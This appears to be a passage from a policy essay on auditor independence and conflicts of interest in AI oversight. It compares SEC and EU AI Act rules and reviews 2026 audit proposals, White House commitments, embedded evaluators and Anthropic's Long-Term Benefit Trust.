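Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X bars an accounting firm from auditing a client, for lack of independence, if the firm, the staff involved in the audit or their immediate families have any direct investment in the client, even a single share. The client can't invest in its auditor either. If the same rule applied to AI, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, which has invested in it, and a developer with even a tiny stake in a deployer couldn't be the official assessor of the deployer's product.

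The rule also covers many of a client's affiliates, including companies the client controls. An auditor of OpenAI therefore couldn't own shares in the OpenAI Deployment Company. The auditor could probably own shares in a start-up in which OpenAI owned only 2%, since OpenAI would have little influence over it.

Under the EU AI Act, governments authorise organisations called notified bodies to check certain high-risk AI products before they go on sale. Article 31 requires these bodies to be independent of the company selling the product, its competitors, and any other "operator" with an economic interest in the product. The Act defines "operator" broadly, and the term probably includes the developer of the underlying model. If so, a notified body that OpenAI controlled couldn't assess a product from a company in which OpenAI held shares. Notified bodies also can't sell consultancy services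 that might compromise their independence.

The American rule is easier to apply because it is specific, while the EU rule deals more directly with a developer's interest in someone else's product. But the EU rule will cover few products. Companies selling AI for hiring or education can generally assess their own systems, and notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

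Neither set of rules removes the conflict that the Gujarat experiment addressed, because listed companies pay their own auditors, and a company that needs a notified body can usually choose one and pay it.

### Proposals and commitments in 2026

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that train the most capable models. Auditors would see private information, including records of how the company makes safety decisions, and could interview staff. They would publish a summary of their conclusions and say how confident readers should be in them. At the highest of four levels, auditors would have enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say this is not yet feasible.

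Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company they audit, but other members of the team could keep theirs if they disclosed them. The paper allows this because the field is small, and many experts own shares in developers that they may be unable to sell quickly. It also says that auditors should not depend heavily on one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but the limit for AI may have to be higher because there are so few leading developers.

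The proposal leaves out companies that only deploy other companies' models. Brundage and colleagues argue that a safer model improves every product built on it, and that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model. Starting with developers is sensible, but even a perfect audit of a model wouldn't show whether its developer had ignored complaints about a company it finances. Some deployers might still be covered, because the paper counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's abilities, for example through further training. The proposal's rules on share ownership apply to the auditor's investments, not the developer's.

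The White House has obtained commitments to outside audits, but they are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the agreement of 29 September, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed to set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and hire outside auditors to do the same by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). There is no penalty for missing the deadline. Further deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

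None of these deadlines concerns deployers or the signatories' stakes in them. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules, so the accord could become stricter.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for a law that would put outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. The plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. Evaluators inside a company would have much of the knowledge that outsiders normally lack. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, in which David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR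 spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

The measures in Amodei's plan also concern the developers' own models. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues' list of what developers should disclose covers the abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models used internally, but not the developers' investments. An evaluator inside a developer could easily examine those investments too, given a list of them and the complaints about each portfolio company. The evaluator could then check whether the developer had handled those complaints in the same way as complaints about other customers. But evaluators who want to be invited back may be reluctant to criticise their hosts, so a law would have to guarantee their access.

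### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic already gives some power to people who don't own its shares. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023, has what Anthropic calls "financially disinterested" trustees. They can choose some of the company's directors, and the trust was designed to let them choose a majority over time. Directors the trustees choose may be more willing than others to accept a loss on Ode if its product turns out to be unsafe.

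The trustees' job is to choose directors, so they don't test models, report incidents or decide which companies can use Claude. The directors they choose may own Anthropic shares. A trustee without Anthropic shares could in principle have money in a company that builds products on Claude. If the trustees learned that Anthropic had treated Ode too leniently, they could eventually replace directors, but they couldn't order a new safety test or cut off Ode's access.
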